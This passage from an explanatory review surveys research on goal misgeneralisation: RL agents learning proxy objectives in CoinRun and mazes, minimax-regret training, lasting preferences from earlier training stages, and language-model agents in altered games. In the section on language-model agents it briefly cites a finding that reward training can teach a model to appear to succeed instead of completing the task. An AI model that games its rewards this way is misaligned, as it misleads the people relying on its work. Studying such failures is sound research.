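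The same training can produce two proxies within one agent. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which predicts the return from each position and helps to improve the policy. In CoinRun, the critic predicted much higher returns near the end of the level, and seeing the coin made no clear difference to its predictions. In the test with the permeable end wall, the predicted return peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept the agent running right. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall.

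### The simple policy comes first

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents can learn a proxy because it gives frequent feedback, which may explain the hoarded keys, or because it is simple. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied simplicity by following agents through training. Their agents search for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and placed randomly in the rest.

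At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The changes were sudden, with long periods in between when the agent hardly improved. The agent started with the corner policy even though most training episodes favored a different one. If the researchers had stopped training early, they would have had an agent with a proxy objective.

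Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. For an idealised learner, they prove that the favoured policy is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where n is the number of episodes so far and λ measures the policy's complexity, or roughly how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce it. Early in training, a simple policy with some regret can have the lowest total. As n grows, the regret term grows much faster than the complexity term, and the learner eventually switches to a more complex policy with less regret.

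Suppose going straight to the cheese has a λ 10 higher and a regret 0.01 lower than going to the corner. The idealised learner switches to the cheese after about 9,100 episodes. If levels with moved cheese become ten times rarer, the difference in regret shrinks to 0.001, and the learner switches only after about 117,000 episodes. This could explain why agents keep following a proxy when doing so rarely reduces their reward in training.

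The formula applies to a learner that weighs all possible settings of the network, and it is still unclear how closely ordinary training resembles this. In the experiments, however, estimated complexity rose whenever regret suddenly fell, as the theory predicts.

### Training where the agent does worst

If levels that expose a proxy are rare, a training program can look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that does this, called minimax-regret training. In the berry game, the bush-visitor gets the best possible score on an ordinary field, so its regret is 0. On a field with six visibly bare bushes, it scores on average 3 points below the best possible score, so its regret is 3. If one training field in a hundred has bare bushes, its average regret across all training fields is only 0.03.

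Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects levels where the agent's regret is as high as possible. Here it would select only fields with bare bushes, which would raise the bush-visitor's average regret from 0.03 to 3. Training then gives the agent a strong incentive to tell full bushes from bare ones. Once the agent has learned to do so, the adversary selects other levels where the agent does badly.

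An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by selecting impossible levels, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. Every policy scores zero on such a level, so the regret is zero and the agent would learn nothing from it. An adversary that looked only for low scores could select it.

Ordinary training can accept a proxy if distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy costs intended reward, are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax-regret training does not have this weakness:

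1. They assume that the agent can see everything that matters about the level it is on. Some policy is then perfect on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin ε of that minimum. It then falls short of the best possible return by at most ε on any level.
3. Its average shortfall on any mixture of levels is therefore also at most ε, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mixture.

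If the agent cannot see everything, the guarantee is weaker, because even the best single policy may have some regret. The guarantee also doesn't show that a real training program will find such a policy.

### How the adversary finds levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two existing methods that approximate minimax-regret training. One of these, a version of prioritised level replay (PLR), works as follows:

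1. The program draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture, lets the agent play them and estimates its regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret in a store of limited size.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used and keeps the changed versions if the agent's regret on them is high.

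To estimate regret, both methods need the best possible return on a level. The researchers tried using the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, and also tried calculating the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in small games like these.

The methods were tested in three maze games: one where the cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and the game with keys and chests. Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 training levels were distinguishing, and the test used only distinguishing levels.

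With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough, and training for much longer helped only slightly. In the corner game, every version of the new methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every non-zero share tested. In nearly all cases, the program used distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mixture, which supports the explanation.

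The methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the program seldom or never found one to store. ACCEL could overcome this, even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture, but only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

The other failure came from poor estimates of regret. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. Chests are rare in the test mazes, and the agent is unlikely to open all of them by chance. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests in a maze, opening one counts as a perfect result, so the estimated regret is zero and ACCEL has no reason to keep that maze.

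Failures in the corner game were often partial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 places, and some agents found it in certain places but not others. Testing only one position could therefore make an agent look better or worse than it was.

Minimax-regret training also needs a correct reward and a way to create the relevant levels. It would not have fixed the agent's behavior in Kangaroo, where punching monkeys earned more points than rescuing the joey, because a policy that rescued the joey would have had higher regret. And if CoinRun's designers had never thought of moving the coin, their level generator would not have produced levels with the coin elsewhere for the adversary to find.

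### Learning one goal and then another

An agent can also learn different goals at different times. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an early goal still affects an agent after it has trained on a new one.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in an 8-by-8 maze, with a new maze in every episode. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in black, red or blue, which made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. For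 a later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Brown and Young gave every agent the same test. They put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs in total. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, without further training.

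Many of these choices have no right answer. If an agent has trained only on red crosses, its reward does not determine whether it should prefer a red diamond or a blue cross. The study therefore shows how a learned objective extends to new objects, and an unexpected choice does not in itself count as goal misgeneralisation.

### Are the preferences consistent?

Brown and Young first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

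probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

For each agent, the researchers calculated scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices for the rest. The scores were right 89.73 per cent of the time about which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This excludes pairs where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

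The agents had not trained on choices between two rewarded objects, so this consistency was not guaranteed. But a network that responds more strongly to some patterns of pixels than to others would also choose consistently, without weighing goals. The scores are useful because they summarize what each agent tends to pursue, which the researchers could then compare with its training.

### What remains of the first goal

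Agents trained in one stage usually responded more to an object's shape than to its colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

When agents were trained on one goal and then another, a colour or shape from the first goal generally kept much of its value, even if it played no part in the second. For example, one agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. It learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses did not show the same preference.

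The order of training made a considerable difference to what the agent learned when the two goals shared a colour or shape, but little otherwise. For example, an agent that trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start did.

The agent's score in the second stage would not show any of this. Scores often fell when the goal changed but recovered quickly, and some did not fall at all, because the agent already pursued the colour or shape that the two goals shared.

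### A model of how preferences form

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. In its simplest form, the value v of an object is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

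p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

For each stage of training, the model adjusts the 10 numbers in small steps to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards uncertainty, since h(p) is highest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. A larger τ therefore represents a less reliable agent. The best value for the goal object is 1/τ, and once it is reached, more training changes nothing. The τ that best fitted the experiments was about 0.7, which gives a best value of about 1.4. At that value, the modelled agent reaches its goal about 81 per cent of the time.

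Each new stage starts with the numbers from the end of the last one. In the table's simplified example, all the numbers start at zero and change at the same speed, and training continues until the goal object is worth 1.4.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
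| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

After training on blue diamonds, nothing in the second stage lowers the values of blue or diamond, so the old preferences remain. After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Training splits the missing 0.7 equally between red and cross, so red ends up stronger, and cross weaker, than they would otherwise have been. Reversing the order of the two stages swaps the values of cross and diamond.

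Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when a bell rings learns little about a light that later comes on with the bell, because the bell already predicts the food.

The full model lets some numbers change faster than others, and training on one colour or shape can affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, all the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler models by measuring how far each model's predictions were from the agents' actual choices. Lower numbers in this table are better, and zero would be perfect. For the last column, they fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

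| Model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model that used only the last stage did much worse than the full model, which is good evidence that earlier training affects the final preferences. The evidence that order matters is weaker. Ignoring order made almost no difference across all agents, but somewhat more when the models predicted two-stage training from one-stage training. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation, and that their model may not fully capture it.

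The full model predicted the agents' more common choice about 88 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent when the researchers looked only at the choice between the two objects, not at how often the agent reached neither. Part of the model's success therefore came from predicting whether an agent would go to either object.

### A policy that people can read

All these studies used an agent's behaviour to infer what it had learned. If the policy is a small decision tree, people can read it directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method for training such trees, and included a case study that Marton (2026) describes in more detail in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*.

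The agent had to reach a goal in a small grid without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained no general rule for finding the goal or getting around lava. The tree's main rules were not to step into lava and to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. These rules were enough to reach the corner on the training map.

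The tree suggested that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and in tests it did get stuck. Neural networks trained on the same map failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. When Marton trained a new tree with the goal and the lava in random places, it learned to recognise the goal and walk to it.

Marton calls the original failure goal misgeneralisation, but it fits the definition of a capability failure better, because an agent that gets stuck is not skilfully pursuing anything. The agent had learned a route that worked on one map, much like the agents that trained on a single map of the lava world. The example also depends on the tree being small enough to read. In a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only pixels, a program would have to identify the objects before the tree could be readable.

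### How far the mazes can be trusted

There is fairly broad evidence that agents can learn a proxy when training levels rarely separate it from the intended goal. This happened in CoinRun and several mazes, with different learning algorithms, and the theorem about ordinary training does not depend on any particular game. How much variety an agent needs is much harder to predict. Moving 2 per cent of the coins made a large difference in CoinRun, but a very similar change had little effect in the corner game until it reached about 10 per cent of levels, so a designer can't assume that either amount is enough for another game.

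It is also hard to predict from one maze which proxy an agent will learn in another. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it favoured colour, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time. Differences in the networks or the pictures could explain the conflicting results. The pictures may well matter, because even within Brown and Young's mazes some colours and shapes had much stronger effects than others.

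Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. They trained each agent only once, so an individual agent's preferences may be partly due to chance, although the patterns across many agents are more reliable. Their objects suit a model that adds separate values for colour and shape. In a game like Crafter, the value of wood depends on what the player already has, so a model that gave wood a fixed value would probably do worse.

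The main reason for studying mazes was that companies train advanced AI systems in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the system's values. The maze results make it plausible that early stages leave preferences that good performance in later stages hides. They can't show how strong this effect would be in a language model, which learns from a huge variety of text before it is trained with rewards.

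## Language-model agents in harder and altered games

A CoinRun agent has to learn from rewards alone that coins matter, but a language model can read this in its instructions. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and most are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. To make one play a game, researchers write a prompt that describes the goal, the available actions and the current state of the game. The model writes some reasoning and an action, the game carries out the action, and the next prompt describes the result.

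Stating the goal in a prompt adds another possible explanation for a poor score. Suppose the prompt for the berry game tells a model to collect berries, and the model visits bare bushes. Like other agents, it may have learned in training to pursue bushes, or it may be unable to tell which ones are bare, but it may also have misread the instruction. A tester could check by changing the instruction to "visit bushes" and leaving the field as it is. If the model treats full and bare bushes alike under both instructions, although it can list the full ones when asked, it is probably pursuing an objective it learned in training.

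*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, describes one way such an objective could arise. When training rewards answers that look correct, a model may learn to appear to succeed instead of completing the task.

If a model has trained on a game, researchers can compare its behaviour before and after a change, as with the agents in earlier sections. Otherwise, the test mostly measures the model's general skill and the effect of any text about the game in its training data.

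### From easy tasks to hard ones

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) studied models trained on particular environments. It used the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 and five text environments. The agent crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, acts in a grid world in BabyAI, does household tasks in ALFWorld, shops on a website in WebShop, and answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA.

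During training, the model attempted each task eight times, and a standard algorithm called GRPO gave each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six fail with 0, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

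Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. The table gives this model's average scores, out of 100, on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
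| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

In BabyAI, ALFWorld and WebShop, agents trained on easy tasks improved more than nine-tenths as much as agents trained on hard ones. In TextCraft they improved about three-quarters as much, and in SearchQA a little under two-thirds as much.

Some tasks may have been classed as hard only because the 7B model was unlucky on them, which would exaggerate these improvements. But the 3B model was not used in the sorting, and training it on easy tasks raised its score on hard TextCraft tasks from 2.3 to 49.4. Training it on the hard tasks raised that score only to 42.2. The hard tasks may have helped less because a model that succeeds about 2 per cent of the time will usually fail all eight attempts, so at first it has little to learn from.

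These are encouraging results, but the hard tasks are new levels of the same game, not variants of it.

A test with the puzzle game Sokoban gave a much worse result. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, first posted in October 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues taught small models to describe the grid and predict the effect of each move, and then trained them with rewards. On small puzzles, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 16.3 to 59.8 per cent. But an agent trained on 6-by-6 grids with one box solved only 0.9 per cent of 10-by-10 puzzles with two boxes.

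The agent failed more than 99 per cent of the time, so it hardly transferred its skill, although Chen and colleagues count this as a successful transfer because a comparison agent solved only 0.1 per cent. The result also comes from a single training run. According to the text, the comparison agent had trained directly on the larger puzzles. If so, they may have been too hard for such a small model, and the test is weak evidence about transfer, as with the Freeway mode that DQN could not learn at all. The test also changed the grid size and the number of boxes together. Testing a large grid with one box and a small grid with two would show which change caused the failures.

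### From one game to another

Xi and colleagues also tested each trained agent in the four environments it had not trained on. The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained on and only 3.4 points in the others.

Transfer between some pairs of environments was much better than this average. Training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both require good searches. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, but afterwards it searched for the key details.

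Training on BabyAI, by contrast, lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. This would be a shortcut, like relying on the enemy paddle in Pong. Hiding the list in BabyAI would test the explanation more directly, because WebShop differs from BabyAI in many other ways.

The damage also occurred when agents trained on BabyAI second. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Agents mostly kept their skills on tasks they had trained on directly. One agent scored 86.5 on WebShop after training on it, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft.

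*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (June 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-1.5B agent trained on ALFWorld completed 66.7 per cent of new ALFWorld tasks but only 5.7 per cent of WebShop tasks. When the agent was also trained to predict the results of its actions, these figures rose to 76.3 and 10.8 per cent.

Training on one game can also make an agent worse at others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, January 2026) first gave Llama-3.1-8B some example plays from every environment except Sokoban, then trained it with rewards on one environment at a time. The environments included SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The table shows the model's success rates, in per cent, before and after the training with rewards.

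| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Then ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Then WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Then Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Then SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success fell in all 12 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment. Xi and colleagues more often found small gains. The two studies used different models. Llama had also just learned from examples of three of these environments, so some of its losses probably came from forgetting those skills.

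Training on Sokoban did less damage than training on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld looks more like SciWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their general ability when their training requires long plans and gives them a lot of information to read. This explanation is tentative because there were only four environments, but they tested part of it by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half the training plays. Total success in the other environments rose by 6 to 33 per cent, depending on the training environment. For example, the success rate of the agent trained on WebShop rose from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent on ALFWorld tasks.

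Most of these failures look like lost skill. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify their agents' mistakes. On WebShop, it attributed 4.3 per cent of errors by agents trained there, and 21.9 per cent by agents trained elsewhere, to losing track of the state or of earlier steps. To look for a learned objective, researchers would have to change the instruction as well as the game. They could train a model on the keys-and-chests maze while keys are scarce, then make keys plentiful and state in the prompt that spare keys are worthless. If the model could repeat this rule correctly but still made detours to collect every key, that would be strong evidence of a proxy objective.

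### A game that changes during play

The remaining experiments tested models that had not trained on the game. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) combined hazards, limited energy and changing rules in one grid game. The player must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but sees only the nearest squares, sometimes wrongly. Hazards reduce the player's score and spread across the grid, and looking further ahead uses energy. Conditions change every 25 steps, the game moves the player to another square every 50 steps, and after 100 steps the player's actions become less reliable or more costly.

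Each of the five models played 50 random games on each size of grid. The table shows the percentage of games they won.

| Model | 6-by-6 | 8-by-8 | 10-by-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's fall from 48 to 26 per cent is probably not due to chance alone. Larger grids make journeys longer and expose the player to more changes, so the fall doesn't show how much each difficulty contributed.

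The models' ranking changed with the size of the grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that different strategies suit different conditions, but chance could explain much of the change. With 50 games, a win rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers also varied one difficulty at a time, with only five games per setting. Some models seemed to improve when their view became less reliable. Such results need repeating, because a model that wins half its games will win all five in about one of every 32 settings.

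Even a perfect player might lose some of these games. By default, a map contains only two visible key fragments. The third can come from a hidden square or from either of two special tiles, each of which gives a key half the time at best. If the hidden squares held nothing useful, about a quarter of the games would be impossible to win, although the paper describes the games as solvable. A model's win rate would be easier to interpret alongside the best possible win rate.

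Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that some models tried to avoid penalties and save steps without being explicitly told to. However, the prompt gave strong hints: it said the model's job was "NOT just to finish", warned that actions had costs, and displayed the current score at every step. The penalties were therefore partly announced, in terms of the penalty designs described earlier.

The scores behind this claim are averages over won games only. A model that wins only short, easy games will appear careful, however many penalties it collects in the games it loses. GPT-5 mini had the best average score on the smallest grid, 6.4 points, but it won fewer games there than GPT-5.2 or either Gemini model. The comparison is more convincing on the largest grid, where GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 won similar numbers of games. GPT-5 mini averaged −2.2 points in 42 steps there, and GPT-5.2 averaged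 −28.3 points in 85 steps. Comparing them on games that both had won would be fairer. A tester could also remove the warnings and the displayed score, then see whether the models still avoided hazards, to find out whether they had avoided hazards to protect their score or had only followed the hints.

### Games with hidden rules

In *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules are deliberately odd. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, but hard work doesn't.

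An agent played each game 5 or 10 times in a row, keeping records from earlier plays, while the model stayed fixed. The researchers repeated this three times from scratch and averaged the best scores, on a scale where 100 is usually the best known or estimated result. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1, GPT-6 Astra 76.2 and GPT-5 mini 34.0.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human players did better, with 84.3. This figure uses the best score among 21 to 30 students in each game, so no one student necessarily played that well in every game. The average participant scored 43.6, far below the leading models. The software used to run a model also affects its score. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5 in the program used to compare the models but 81.8 in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. A similar improvement would put Claude Opus 5.5 above the best human scores.

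In ten of the games, the characters, menus or other details change with every play while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared playing these changing versions with repeating one fixed version. The table shows the agents' average gain in points per play over ten plays.

| Model | Same details each time | New details each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
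| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Six of the seven models improved more slowly when the details changed. An agent in a fixed game can improve just by repeating its best moves, so some slowing is expected. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 slowed only a little, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster, which suggests that these models had learned something about the rules. An agent that starts with a high score has less room to improve, so a small improvement doesn't always mean poor learning.

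Records of individual games show the difference more clearly. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. GPT-5 mini played it five times in one run, and in three of those plays it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had rejected dishes from that position before. Kimi K3 compared the dishes that the king had accepted and worked out that sourness made no difference to him. A rule about the king's tastes still works after the menu changes, unlike a choice based on menu position.

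An agent may also know the rules but plan badly. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay in which rooms, but assigned rooms one at a time until a later guest had no safe room. It was pursuing the stated goal, so this was a capability failure.

The office game could reveal more about objectives, because its hidden rule conflicts with ordinary good conduct. An agent that keeps working hard may not have discovered that stealing lunches raises its score. Another may know this but refuse to steal because its earlier training discouraged dishonesty. Both would get low scores, and a tester would have to read their notes to tell them apart. Most people would not want to train an agent out of refusing to steal.

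A model can also fail a game with hidden rules because it can't make sense of what it sees. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark released in March, presents puzzles on coloured grids without instructions and measures how many actions an agent needs the first time it sees them. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels combine familiar mechanics into harder puzzles and count for more of the score. In August, *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of these games as closely as possible in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without seeing the rules. The text versions are not exact copies, but the result suggests that much of the games' difficulty lies in reading the grid. *DiG-bench* also runs its own games with and without the rules in the prompt, which helps show whether an agent has trouble discovering a rule or using it.

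### Familiar games in disguise

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about well-known games, so they may play well partly from memory. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, explains that researchers increasingly use altered rules and unfamiliar positions for this reason.

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe without changing its structure. Players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged like this:

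| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so choosing 5 is the same as taking the centre square. In a second version, the researchers added 5 to every number, which raised the winning total to 30. In a third, the players had to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The best moves are the same in every version, so the new description must be the cause if a model plays worse.

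Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Ordinary game | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
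| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises made little difference overall, which is true of the three strongest models, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 lost more than 20 points on the river story. The strongest models did far better than the Atari agents that failed when an object changed colour, though they needed to write more text. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens (short pieces of text) per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the river story.

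The models may still have recognised the disguised game as tic-tac-toe and relied on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83 per cent of its reasoning summaries for each version. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in only 26 per cent of summaries for the version with a total of 30, where 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. This suggests that Flash Lite could work out good moves from the rules, though it may have recognised the game without naming it.

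GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 ordinary games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one that sometimes made mistakes. Most of the difference came from illegal or unreadable moves, which ended 8 games against the perfect opponent and 23 against the weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent led the model into less familiar positions, much as the uneven attacker did with the defenders that Raghu and colleagues trained.

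The strongest models also had trouble in a larger game. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all 10 games of Connect Four against an opponent that moved at random, and lost all 10 against one that searched ahead. The losses were a failure of skill, since the prompt stated the goal and the models pursued it well against the random player.

Memory seems to matter more in the card game Slay the Spire, where players build a deck as they go. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey from September, describes a test called SpireBench in which Lowe and Keemink consistently renamed every term in the game. The renaming showed that the models' performance depended partly on what they already knew about the game. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that SpireBench tested 20 models at a high difficulty level, and that the leading ones matched the average human player but remained far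 behind experts. A player can work out tic-tac-toe from its rules in a few minutes, but learning which cards combine well takes many games. A human expert would probably also play worse at first if every card had a new name, so a drop in performance after renaming doesn't mean that a model's knowledge of the game was shallow.
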